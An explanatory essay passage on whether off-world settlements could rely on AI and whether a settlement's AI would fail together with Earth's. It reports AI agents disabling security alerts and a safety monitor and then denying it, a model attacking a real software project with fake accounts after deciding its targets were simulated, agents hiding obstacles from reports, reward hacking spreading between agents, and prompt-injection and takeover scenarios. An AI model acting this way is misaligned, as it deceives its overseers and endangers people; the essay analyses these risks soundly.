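Redesign and manufacturing require much more knowledge. To work out the change of acid in the urine processor themselves, settlers would have to identify the deposit, trace it to the urine and the acid, choose a substitute acid, check that it still stopped microbes and did not damage the seals, and find a way to produce it. In an industrial society, different companies and professions do these jobs. A settlement could get the knowledge from its own people, Earth or AI, but would have only its people and AI if Earth could no longer help.

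### How many trades a settlement needs

Even a modest industry would need people who could find and refine ores, make steel, glass, plastics and acids, machine metal, wind motors, repair electronics and write software. The settlement would also need farmers, microbiologists, doctors, dentists and teachers. In 2020 the French researcher Jean-Marc Salotti estimated that as few as 110 people might be able to survive independently on Mars. His method compares the hours of work needed for survival with the hours the settlers have available, allowing for the time they save by sharing things such as buildings and tools. The estimate is a useful lower bound on labour, but 110 people could have enough hours and still lack the knowledge to make a semiconductor or treat a rare cancer.

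The arithmetic used for spare parts also gives a rough estimate of how many people it would take to preserve the knowledge. Suppose, for illustration, that a settlement needs 200 specialities, about one for each of the station's manufacturers, that training a replacement takes ten years, and that each specialist has a 5 percent chance of dying or becoming unable to work in that time. With two specialists in each field, the chance of losing at least one field completely within ten years is about 39 percent. With three, it is about 2.5 percent, but that takes 600 specialists, not counting children, retired people and everyone who does other work. Fewer people would be needed if some mastered two or three specialities. The calculation assumes that losses are independent, but an epidemic or a workshop fire could kill or disable all three specialists in a field at once.

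Much of the knowledge is also hard to write down, as the lightning strike on Apollo 12 showed. Defense Media Network says the engineers who support the station from the Mission Evaluation Room have rare experience and institutional knowledge that manuals do not replace. It adds that more of this knowledge is spread among NASA's centres and partners.

One AI could store the written knowledge of hundreds of specialists and keep it available after they retired. It would still need people or robots to do the physical work, as well as machine tools, laboratories and materials. The more residents could do themselves, the less the settlement would depend on the AI. If the AI failed, a town with three metallurgists would lose some speed and good advice, but a town with none would be unable to do metallurgy. If the same AI covered hundreds of fields, one fault could affect them all.

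A settlement could also drift from one position to the other without deciding to. Jones, who repaired missile electronics in the 1960s, calls fault diagnosis a lost art, because modern electronics seldom fail and are cheaper to replace than to repair. Engineers lost the skill because they had little reason to practise it. Settlers whose AI handled every difficult repair would have even less reason. A town that wanted to keep its metallurgists skilled would have to give them real faults to solve while the AI was still working.

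## How well current AI does these jobs

A settlement could leave difficult repairs and expert advice to AI only if the AI was both capable and trustworthy. A trustworthy AI does the job people asked for, stays within the limits they set and reports honestly on what it did. A capable AI may not be trustworthy, since one skilled enough to rewrite an air plant's software could also disable its alarms. No AI has run a settlement yet, so the evidence has to come from related work.

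### Planning a drive on Mars

On 8 and 10 December 2025, the Perseverance rover on Mars made the first AI-planned drives on another world. According to *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026), published by JPL, the NASA laboratory that operates the rover, human drivers normally study the terrain and set waypoints no more than 100 metres apart. For these drives, Anthropic's AI model Claude chose the waypoints from orbital images and slope data. The rover drove 210 metres on the first day and 246 on the second.

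Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* describes how engineers first gave Claude data and advice from years of driving the rover. Claude then built a path from ten-metre segments, criticised its draft, revised it and wrote the commands. The engineers ran the commands through a simulation that modelled more than 500,000 variables and made only minor changes. For example, they divided one part of the route more finely because photographs from the ground, which Claude had not seen, gave a clearer view of sand ripples beside a narrow corridor. Sand can end a mission, and the Spirit rover never got out of a sand trap it drove into in 2009.

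The engineers expect this method to halve planning time. That would help people who send robots to scout a site or haul soil, but two successful drives are too few to establish how often an AI's plan would strand a rover. The conditions were also unusually good. NASA had planned rover drives for 28 years, it had a trusted simulator, and the rover's own navigation software could steer around obstacles missing from the plan. A new air plant would have a much shorter operating record. Claude planned the drives on Earth, so a settlement that had lost contact would need its own computers to run a similar model.

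### Planning with a checker

*AstroAgentBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested five AI *agents* on harder planning problems. An agent is a program in which a language model works through a task in many steps, often by writing and running its own code. Each agent had two hours for each of 35 problems, five of each of seven kinds. A separate program then checked whether the plan was physically possible, for instance whether a satellite could see its target and turn towards it in time, and scored the plan's value. The table compares the best agent's average score with that of the best specialised methods.

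| Task | Best AI agent | Best specialised methods |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduling satellites that observe Earth | 72.9 | 76.0 |
| Photographing a whole region | 73.2 | 86.4 |
| Adding relay satellites to a network | 64.9 | 61.8 |
| Designing a group of satellites to revisit targets | 76.5 | 71.0 |
| Sharing out antenna time | 69.5 | 61.6 |
| Choosing which photographs to take | 61.9 | 60.9 |
| Taking matching pairs of images for 3D views | 68.9 | 96.1 |

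The best agent beat the specialised methods on four of the seven tasks, but no agent was best at everything. Kimi K2.6 scored highest of the agents for photographing regions but only 0.25 for paired images. More than a fifth of the 175 runs achieved nothing, with 22 ending in an invalid plan and 16 in a valid plan that scored zero.

Some agents solved the wrong problem. In one run on paired images, an agent invented its own version of the task and passed a test it had written for it, but the real checker rejected the plan. In 22 percent of all runs, the agent saved a plan before it read the main instructions. The benchmark's instructions were ambiguous about which direction counted as positive, which contributed to some of the failures on paired images.

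The successful agents usually consulted the checker and corrected their work. When Claude Opus 4.6 was designing a group of satellites, one of its plans pointed a satellite 30.041 degrees away from vertical, over the limit of 30. It concluded from the error that its model of the orbits was slightly wrong, and replaced it. It used the checker about 14 times per problem on that kind of task and had the best score of any agent, but it never used the checker on regional photography, where it scored 21.

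Settlers would face similar problems when they divided power, water and working hours among competing jobs. The benchmark's checker is harder to reproduce. A simulation of the habitat could test an AI's plan before anyone acted on it, but only for the effects that the simulation included. Settlers might discover other effects, such as changes to the air they breathe, only after acting on the plan. In the benchmark, a bad plan did no harm and the agent could try again.

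The agents' scores probably understate what AI can do now, because developers have released stronger models since. But Wang and colleagues warn against relying on current agents in real missions without expert review, certified planning software, independent checks and human authority over decisions. They found that written procedures and notes from earlier problems helped two of the agents, though unevenly. A good repair log would therefore help a settlement improve its AI as well as train its people.

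### A simulated base

*Agent Mars* is closer in subject to a settlement but is a weaker test of ability. A language model plays all 93 members of a Martian base, made up of 71 human roles and 22 controllers for equipment such as the airlock, the reactor and the rovers. One of the 13 scenarios is an emergency in which the base's voltage drops, the carbon dioxide remover has to work harder than usual and a spacesuit sensor gives a strange reading, all while Earth is out of contact. The agents have to produce a 30-minute plan to stabilise the base, say who leads what, list the tasks in order and define when normal work can resume.

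The developers ran each arrangement 20 times and compared the averages. Allowing a backup to take over a machine when its usual controller was unavailable reduced failures in the emergency from 0.70 to 0.25 per run. Letting some teams contact each other directly and putting the relevant specialists in charge cut the time needed to plan a scientific trip from 61 seconds to 30.

These results are about coordination. By default, the overall score is

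S = 0.4 × 20/(T + 20) + 0.2 × 50/(M + 50) + 0.25 × 3/(F + 3) + 0.15 × 5/(R + 5)

where T is the running time in seconds, M is the number of messages, F is the number of failures and R is the number of times a backup took over. A failure can be a machine that nobody controls, a broken safety rule or a missing part of the required plan, and each counts the same. The first failure lowers the score by 0.0625. Finishing in 30 seconds instead of 60 raises it by 0.06. A base that lost control of its reactor could therefore make up nearly all of the lost points by finishing its discussion sooner.

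The check for missing parts looks for things such as required sections, so a plan with the right headings could pass even if it didn't provide enough breathable air. The failure figures may also be unreliable, because an average of whole numbers over 20 runs has to be a multiple of 0.05, but many of the reported averages are 0.01.

The developers acknowledge that the simulation leaves out continuous physics and sensor noise. It also does not model an air supply, so a high score does not show that a base would survive. Planners could still use it to rehearse who should report to whom, and who takes over a machine when its operator is ill.

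Both tests are also too short to show whether an AI could run a base for months without forgetting what it had promised or letting small errors build up. Planning for an eight-hour shift at the simulated base takes about three or four minutes, and scenarios lasting many Martian days are left to future work. The agents in *AstroAgentBench* worked for at most two hours.

### Agents that weakened their own monitoring

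Tests of AI ability are mostly based on the assumption that the AI is trying to do what people want. Two incidents at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, show why that assumption needs its own evidence. *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, covers the account the company gave on 20 October 2026. In one incident earlier that month, an agent doing routine work switched off automatic alerts to the security team. Someone had told it not to send messages while it searched the company's chat system, and it applied that instruction to safety alerts too.

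The other agent was moving a program and removed its safety monitor so that the new version would match an existing one. It then told the user it had not done so. Both agents had considered whether to keep the safeguards. *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), an ABC News report carried by The Pulse of NH, adds that OpenAI thinks the behavior might be a "benign" kind of over-persistence but has no satisfying explanation for it.

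This could easily happen in a habitat. When one pump stops, a crew may face more than 30 alarms, as in NASA's replay of the cooling failure. A tired resident might ask the AI to silence the repeated alarms overnight, and an AI that read the request as loosely as OpenAI's agent did might also silence the carbon dioxide alarm. If the AI then denied doing so, residents looking for the cause of their headaches would rule out a problem with the alarm system. Software engineers can often restore a deleted monitor from an earlier version, but restoring the alarm would not undo any carbon dioxide exposure while it was off.

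Two incidents do not give a failure rate, however, because they say nothing about how many similar tasks went well.

### An attack outside the test

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated computer network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the testers had deliberately left internet access on and disabled the safeguards that Anthropic uses in its general releases. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the test that affected real people and organisations. In the most serious case, it tried to get malicious code into a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that the attempt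 caused no harm.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the situation in a simulation. They gave the model a summary of what it had done so far, then either let it continue or asked whether continuing would be harmful. The model often attacked in situations where, when asked, it said an attack would harm real people. The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports that the attack rate did not fall when the researchers added to the summary that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. The model frequently justified itself by concluding, on invalid grounds, that the people were simulated.

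The choice of model made a large difference. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that when Anthropic replayed the original run from one point, Mythos 5 began the attack 83 percent of the time, compared with 0 to 13 percent for three other models. But Järviniemi and colleagues found similar problems in models from several companies, so a settlement could not avoid them just by switching suppliers.

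A habitat controller would have no reason to attack a software project and might have no connection to the internet, so the nine runs in 43 are weak evidence of how often it would misbehave. It is worrying, though, that the model kept going after its permitted methods had failed. If the carbon dioxide remover in one module broke, an AI that had to keep the gas low there might take clean air from another module that it had orders to leave alone.

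The excuse that a situation is only simulated could also be more dangerous in a settlement than in an office. Settlers would hold frequent drills, and their AI would probably have trained on thousands of simulated leaks and fires. If it mistook a real leak for a drill, it might sacrifice a section with people in it. Settlers also could not rely on asking the AI beforehand whether a plan was harmful, since Mythos 5 could give the right answer and attack anyway.

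### How often models cheat

The institute had already found a broader tendency to break rules in cybersecurity tests, as The Decoder reports in *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. Some models recognised that an action was against the rules and took it anyway. The institute treats its cheating rates as minimums because the automated monitor that searched the records may have missed some cases. It also warns that a constant rate of cheating could do more harm as models improve, because stronger models may find methods more damaging or harder to detect.

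In December 2026, the safety company Gray Swan published a comparison of how often AI models engage in *reward hacking*, which means exploiting loopholes to get a high score without doing the task. The life-support plan that earned its score by keeping a simulated crew short of air was an early and very simple example of reward hacking. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives the rates across 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, at 0.8 percent. The rate was 4.1 percent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9 percent for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

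The differences between models matter because a settlement may have few to choose from. It could not rely on a model that ran only on a company's computers on Earth, so it would need its own copy. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, would be the easiest to take, but those from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst for cheating. SpaceX could install a model from xAI, which it owns, but Grok's result suggests that convenience would be a poor reason to choose it.

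Gray Swan also measured how often attackers could take control of a model by hiding instructions in the material it processed. The success rate ranged from 2.3 percent for one of Google's Gemini 4 models to 94.3 percent for an Nvidia model. The risk would be lower in a settlement that had lost contact with Earth, since fewer strangers could send material to its models, though a resident could still attempt an attack.

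These percentages do not predict how often AI would cheat in a habitat. The tests measure cheating where it is possible, but in much of a habitat's daily work an agent would gain nothing by cheating. Physical processes also leave less room for some kinds of cheating. An agent that can make a software test pass by editing it cannot stop a seal from leaking by changing a file. But it could change the pressure reading or falsely report that it had finished the repair.

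A low score may also make a system look better than it is. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's safety assessment, which found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra had. It was also more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. A maintenance system that did this might replace four of five worn seals and not report that it couldn't reach the fifth.

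### When agents work in teams

A settlement would probably use several agents, with one watching the air, another the power supply, and others the farm and the stored supplies. Each agent could check the rest, but a problem could also go unattended if each assumed that another was dealing with it.

Many problems in a habitat involve more than one agent's job. When a worn heat exchanger lets water into the carbon dioxide remover, the agent responsible for temperature and the one responsible for air could each leave the problem to the other. Mission control reduces this risk by assigning a controller to each system and a flight director to oversee them all. A settlement could do the same, with agents as the controllers and a person as the flight director.

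In *Agent Mars*, making the agents vote on proposals reduced failures in the emergency but increased them in daily operations. The paper's failure figures are too doubtful to support strong conclusions, but they give no reason to expect that more discussion will always make a base safer.

### Small error rates and many decisions

Even a very reliable AI could do a lot of damage if it made enough decisions. Imagine that a settlement's AI makes 1,000 consequential decisions a day, such as which valve to open or which alarm to treat as false, and that one in 100,000 is harmful. The expected number of harmful actions per year is

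1,000 × 365 / 100,000 = 3.65

or about 3.7. The settlers might not notice for months, since the average gap between harmful actions would be 100 days. If people and fixed safety rules caught and reversed 99 percent of them, one would get through about every 27 years. That may be tolerable if the uncaught mistake spoils a tank of algae, but not if it empties the only habitat.

Slow processes would help people catch mistakes. They would have days to notice a wrong setting on an oxygen generator, whereas an agent can delete a database in a second. But slow processes also hide mistakes, as when a badly timed burn in the incinerator causes an oxygen shortage weeks later. By then the AI would have made thousands more decisions, and the settlers would have to work out which one caused the shortage.

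It would also be hard to prove that the error rate was low enough. If the true rate is p, the chance of no harmful action in n decisions is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>, which falls below 5 percent when n is about 3/p. Showing with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below one in 100,000 therefore takes about 300,000 decisions with no harmful ones, or 300 days of operation at 1,000 decisions a day. Limiting harmful actions to an average of one per century would require a rate below one in 36.5 million, which would take about 300 years to demonstrate.

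Many copies of the AI could make the same number of decisions much faster in simulated habitats. But the result would apply to a real habitat only if the AI behaved the same way in both. It may behave differently if it recognises a test or mistakes real people for simulated ones.

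## How a settlement's AI could fail together with Earth's

Testing many copies of an AI in simulated habitats saves time because the copies behave alike. This also means that any fault the testers miss is present in every copy, including those at work on Earth. Settlers who brought such an AI with them could lose control of it for the same reason as people on Earth, whom the settlers were meant to outlive. This would be a *correlated failure*, meaning the two failures occur together more often than they would if they were independent.

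### What correlation does to a backup

Suppose that, over some period, AI has the same probability p of destroying civilization on Earth and of destroying a settlement. The correlation ρ is 0 if the two failures are independent and 1 if neither ever happens without the other. The chance of losing both is

P(both fail) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

The first term is the chance that two unrelated failures coincide, and the second is the extra risk from shared causes. Without a settlement, the chance of losing everyone is simply p, so the settlement reduces it by

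p − P(both fail) = (1 − ρ) × p(1 − p)

The protection therefore shrinks in a straight line as the correlation rises. The table shows what happens when p is 10 percent.

| Correlation ρ | Chance that both fail | Chance that the settlement fails if Earth does | Risk the settlement removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 10% | 9 points |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 55% | 4.5 points |
| 0.9 | 9.1% | 91% | 0.9 points |
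| 1 | 10% | 100% | None |

At a correlation of 0.9, a second world would lower the risk of extinction only from 10 to 9.1 percent. Halving the risk from AI on Earth would lower it to 5 percent without any settlement.

The two failures need not happen together. If a flaw destroyed Earth and then killed the settlers 30 years later, nobody would be left to send more settlers. Nobody can measure ρ for two inhabited worlds, because there has only been one, but analysts can examine how a fault could affect both, much as the beta-factor model does for identical machines.

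### The same model or the same training data

If the settlers run a copy of a model that people also use on Earth, they have all its flaws from the first day. A different model may still share some of those flaws. Software engineers found in the 1980s that programs written separately often contain the same faults.

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, had 27 students at two American universities each write a program to decide whether radar echoes came from a threatening missile. The students were not allowed to discuss the work with each other. Every program passed 200 trial cases, and 23 of the 27 then got more than 99.9 percent of a million further tests right. If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed on the same test about 126 times. This happened 1,255 times, and on two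 tests eight programs failed together.

The shared faults appeared at both universities. For example, more than one student forgot that three points can lie on a straight line when the angle between them is zero, as well as 180 degrees. The most experienced real-time programmer in the group also made several mistakes that others had made. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so that people working independently make mistakes in the same places.

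Programs written by AI also fail together. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents and obtained 48 working programs in three programming languages. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of the million tests, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently. The most common mistake was to calculate the circle through three points when the task called for the smallest circle containing them, which is sometimes different.

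Ron and colleagues also calculated the correlation between the failures of each pair of programs, which is the same quantity as ρ. More than half of the programs never failed, so they had no failures to compare. The other 21 formed 210 pairs. The correlation was exactly 1 in 121 of these pairs and zero or below in 56, so most pairs either failed in exactly the same cases or showed no tendency to fail together. Knowing whether two programs came from the same agent system did little to predict which, since the correlation was exactly 1 in 65 percent of pairs from the same system and 55 percent of pairs from different ones.

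Using several programs can still help. When Ron and colleagues let three programs vote, the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131 per million tests. If the programs had failed independently, the average would have been less than one. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar shortfall across 224 programming problems. Voting among three or five programs achieved a little over 40 percent of the improvement expected from independent failures, and less than 30 percent when one model had written all the programs.

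Language models also share mistakes when they answer questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models. On one set of questions with four possible answers, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected from random guessing among the wrong answers. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Settlers would want the best model available, but that model may be more likely to share mistakes with the best models on Earth.

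Later papers report similar results in other subjects. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. These correlations are between the sizes and directions of forecasting errors, so they cannot be used directly as values of ρ in the formula. The paper suggests overlapping training data as one cause, since all the large models learn from much of the same internet. Similar methods of training on human feedback may be another.

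Settlers could look for models that really differ. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) compared 38 models by compressing their answers separately and then in pairs. Two texts with similar patterns compress better together than two unrelated ones. With an adjustment for character frequency, the least similar pairs had about half as much correlated failure as the most similar pairs. Comparing the answers by meaning barely predicted correlated failure. Even the least similar pairs shared more errors than chance would produce.

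None of these experiments involved a catastrophe, and two models that get the same law question wrong might not turn on their users at the same time. But the experiments do show that having different makers is weak evidence that two models will fail independently. More testing may not settle whether they will. In a NASA paper, *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argue that experiments cannot justify assuming independent failures at the very low failure rates that life-critical software needs.

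Shared mistakes would also make second opinions less useful. Suppose the settlement's AI recommends a repair to the air plant and an AI on Earth agrees. If both learned from the same faulty manual, their agreement is weak evidence that the repair is safe. Kim and colleagues found that a model used to grade other models' answers gave too much credit to models less accurate than itself, partly because it accepted errors it shared with them. An AI inspecting new software from Earth could let faults through in the same way.

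### Updates, chips and suppliers

A settlement's software might work at first and become faulty later. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent Windows computers around the world a routine configuration file that made them crash. According to CrowdStrike's *Technical Details on Today's Outage* (2024), the company released the file at 04:09 UTC and corrected it 78 minutes later. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the file affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1 percent of all Windows machines. The disruption was still widespread because many critical services used CrowdStrike.

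CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the underlying fault to a feature introduced in February, which expected 21 pieces of information when the program supplied only 20. This did no harm at first because the files allowed any value in the 21st position. The tests did the same, so they missed the problem. The July file was the first to require a particular value there. When the program tried to check it, it read past the end of its data and crashed.

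Even with Mars at its farthest from Earth, a settlement there that installed updates automatically would have received CrowdStrike's faulty file almost an hour before the correction left Earth. A settlement that waited a day to install updates, or that ran Linux, would not have been affected. CrowdStrike has since begun releasing such files in stages and letting customers choose when to install them.

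By 29 July, ten days after the outage began, about 99 percent of the usual number of CrowdStrike's Windows installations were online again. A recovery that slow could come too late in a habitat where rising carbon dioxide could impair people's thinking within 14 hours. A shared fault can therefore be an expensive nuisance on Earth but fatal in a settlement. Humanity would survive the loss of the settlement, but would have to build another backup before the next disaster.

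A settlement's hardware could also fail together with Earth's. Even if settlers chose an unusual AI model, they might run it on the same chips as everyone else. A design flaw that made the chips wear out after 12 years would appear on both worlds at about the same time, and spare chips would have it too. Earth could redesign the chip, but a settlement without a chip factory would have to wait for replacements from Earth, which would never arrive if the flaw contributed to a collapse there.

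### Messages between AI systems

AI systems on Earth and in a settlement would probably exchange repair logs, plans and software. These exchanges could spread flawed behavior from one system to another, even if nobody sent a faulty program or meant any harm.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent had to write a program, but one of its tests was faulty, so a correct program failed. The instructions forbade agents to write code just to pass the faulty test. In the first experiment, 7 percent of agents working alone did so anyway. When agents could see a record that listed a teammate's cheat as accepted, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent when the record held only honest work.

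Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the latest work of only six neighbours. One agent in each network had instructions to cheat every time. On the first problem, the share of agents that cheated grew from 11 to 30 percent over three more rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent for the others.

This kind of spread can happen even over a slow connection. For example, maintenance agents on Earth might discover that they can get a repair approved sooner by entering last month's pressure reading instead of waiting for a new one. Their log would reach Mars 20 minutes later with the repair marked "approved". Agents there with the same repair to do would then have a method and apparent permission to use it.

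Rejecting bad work does not fully prevent other agents from copying it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that could see the cheats copied them, even though the record labelled nearly all of the cheats as rejected. A settlement would do better to remove such examples from the logs than to mark them as wrong. Warnings also helped. After three rounds, cheating was at 12 percent in networks where honest agents pointed out the faulty test, compared with 30 percent in networks without such warnings.

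The results depend heavily on the model. The networks consisted of copies of one OpenAI model, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test every time it saw an accepted cheat. The habit also did not always last. On a second problem, all 3,055 agents in the networks followed the rules. In a separate experiment, 70 percent of agents who had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem, but a fresh agent who received only its predecessor's notes was barely more likely to cheat than usual. All the tasks involved programming, so whether agents would as readily copy a shortcut that could suffocate someone remains unknown.

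### Services on Earth and deliberate attack

A settlement with a sound AI of its own could still depend on computers on Earth. It might send data there to retrain the AI, or use software that checks once a year whether its licence is valid. If a catastrophe shut down Earth's computers, these services would always fail too, and that is the event the settlement was built to survive. The dependence might also be hard to notice, because everything would work normally until the first licence check went unanswered. Settlers could find most of these links by disconnecting from Earth for a few months while they could still reconnect.

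An attacker can target every site at once, whereas accidental faults spread only as far as circumstances allow. A hacker who finds a hidden instruction that takes control of one copy of a model can try it on all the others. A misaligned AI that had taken over Earth would be even better placed to attack a settlement whose model was also available on Earth, because it could test thousands of messages on local copies and send only the one that worked.

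The philosopher Toby Ord thinks the correlation is close to 1. In a passage from his book *The Precipice*, quoted in *Space settlement and the time of perils* (Rendall, 2024), he describes disease, war, tyranny and the permanent adoption of bad values as somewhat more likely to affect one planet if they affect another. He considers unaligned artificial general intelligence and vacuum collapse (a hypothetical change in the structure of space that would spread outwards and destroy everything it reached) "almost completely correlated", so if they affect one planet they will probably affect all of them. Ord concludes that settling space would not be enough to eliminate the risk of extinction. If ρ were 0.98 in the earlier example, a settlement would lower that risk from 10 to 9.8 percent.

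### Settlements that cut themselves off

Matthew Rendall accepts Ord's claim for vacuum collapse but doubts it for AI. A harmful program sent by radio needs someone to receive it, and Rendall thinks some settlements would refuse to listen. People might leave Earth for religious or moral reasons and want little to do with it afterwards. Others might settle somewhere remote specifically to preserve humanity, and ban contact because they feared what Ord describes.

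Rendall admits that some settlers would evade such bans. Even totalitarian governments in the twentieth century could not stop people listening to foreign radio, and a superintelligent AI might be very good at persuading settlers to listen. But only a few settlements would have to succeed. If ten settlements each had a 10 percent chance of staying cut off and surviving, the chance that at least one did would be 1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 65 percent. This calculation assumes that the ten succeed or fail independently, which they would not if they had all brought the same AI.

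Readers commenting under *Space settlement and the time of perils* raise two objections. One is that an attacker can send a spacecraft, so it does not need a receiver. A machine built to kill people is much easier to send than a colony. Today's spacecraft can reach Pluto in about ten years, and settlers living in sealed habitats would be easier to kill than people on Earth. An AI able to destroy humanity on Earth could therefore probably reach the settlers too.

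Rendall answers that settlers might see the machine coming and have time to prepare, and that an AI would need strange motives to hunt down a few hermits. Another reader adds that lasers would not solve the attacker's problem, citing an estimate that they are effective against a target that can react only to about one light-second, which is less than the distance to the Moon. The first objector replies to Rendall that an AI that wanted all available matter for computing would have the same reason to go to Pluto as to clear an isolated island on Earth.

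Distance is a weak defence against an AI that controls Earth's industry and has decades to use it. A warning would do little for a town of 500 people that could not shoot down a spacecraft. The point about motives is stronger, because an AI could kill everyone on Earth to avoid interference and then have no reason to kill settlers who could not interfere. Isolation might save the settlers in that case, unless the AI had a use for their asteroid.

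The other objection is that people cannot live on another world without technology at least as advanced as today's, and for a long time they might also need supplies from Earth. This rules out Rendall's suggestion that some settlements might give up modern technology, or lose it in a disaster, and survive for a long time in Neolithic conditions. That could work only on a planet with breathable air, and Earth is the only one in the solar system. His suggestion that a settlement could use its own superintelligence to block harmful messages is more realistic for the solar system, but it assumes that the settlers can trust that superintelligence.

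### The price of isolation

Cutting contact would stop only some of the shared causes of failure.

| Shared cause | When it reaches the settlement | What cutting contact does |
|---|---|---|
| Same model or training data | Before the settlers leave | Nothing |
| Software updates | Whenever Earth sends one | Stops bad updates and useful patches |
| Chips and other parts | With each cargo | Stops new flaws and all replacements |
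| Messages between AI systems | Continuously | Stops them, including warnings |
| Services on Earth | When Earth fails | Brings the loss forward to a time when Earth can still help |
| Deliberate attack | When the attacker chooses | Blocks messages but not spacecraft |

The CrowdStrike outage shows how a software flaw could persist in a settlement isolated from Earth. A settlement that cut contact in June 2024 would never have received the bad file, but it would have kept the program with the wrong count. Years later, long after CrowdStrike had fixed the flaw on Earth, one of the settlement's own engineers might have written a rule that used the 21st item and crashed every computer in the habitat.

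Settlers would also lose expert advice and replacement parts, which would make their own failures more likely. When Earth and the settlement have different failure probabilities, p<sub>E</sub> and p<sub>S</sub>, the formula becomes

P(both fail) = p<sub>E</sub>p<sub>S</sub> + ρ√(p<sub>E</sub>(1 − p<sub>E</sub>)p<sub>S</sub>(1 − p<sub>S</sub>))

Suppose that Earth and the settlement each have a 10 percent chance of failing while they are in contact, and that the correlation between their failures, ρ, is 0.5. The chance of losing both is then 5.5 percent. If the settlement cuts off all contact, ρ falls to 0.1, but without help from Earth the settlement's chance of failing rises to 40 percent. The chance of losing both is then 4 percent from coincidence plus about 1.5 percent from shared causes, or about 5.5 percent again. Cutting contact would not have made the settlement a better backup.

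A settlement loses much less by cutting contact with Earth as it becomes able to make what it needs, such as software patches and pumps. Until it can, it is not self-sufficient, so it could not replace Earth anyway.

Settlers would also have to decide early, because news of a disaster on Earth would travel no faster than a harmful message from whatever caused it, and the two might arrive together. As a compromise, people could read messages from Earth on a separate screen, with nothing from Earth allowed to reach the computers that run the habitat. This would preserve most of the advice and keep out faulty files, but a clever AI could still persuade someone to copy something across.

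### Learning from another world's failure

Some people expect that living on separate worlds would make AI safer. Michael Garrett, an astronomer at the University of Manchester, asks in *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare* (2024) why astronomers have found no signs of other civilisations. He suggests that most of them may develop superintelligent AI and be destroyed by it within 100 to 200 years, before they can establish themselves on other planets.

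He thinks a species that did spread out in time would have better prospects. If AI destroyed the people on one planet, those elsewhere might survive and "immediately learn from these failures". People could also try out advanced AI at distant outposts without putting everyone at risk.

In the formula, Garrett's survivors would make the correlation negative, because a failure on one world would make a failure on the other less likely. This could help only a little in the earlier example, because two independent worlds that each have a 10 percent chance of failing have only a 1 percent chance of failing together. Learning could remove at most that 1 percent, whereas shared causes could raise it by as much as 9 percentage points. Learning would be worth more over several centuries, since each lesson would also lower the risk in later periods.

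Garrett's argument depends on "isolated environments" and on each planet having independent experience. The AI that fails must be unable to leave its planet, and the survivors elsewhere must not be running the same AI, or they may have only days to act on what they learn. They also need to find out what went wrong, which requires some contact with the planet where it happened. A short written report would be enough for a simple fault, such as a controller that opens both doors of an airlock at once. A misaligned AI that hid its aims until it was in control would be much harder to learn from, because it could write the report itself.

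Garrett's own timetable makes this independence less likely. He expects superintelligence to arrive well before humanity has a lasting presence on other planets, and he thinks AI will probably be a key tool for getting there. The first settlers would then bring an AI developed on Earth and running on chips from Earth, and their experience with it would come from its use on Earth.

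## Designs that need less AI or trust it less

Settlers who had to bring an AI from Earth could still decide which jobs it did and what it could do without their approval. Larger stockpiles, simpler machines and more trained people would leave fewer jobs for it. For the remaining jobs, settlers could limit it to giving advice and have something else check that advice.

### Storing air and water

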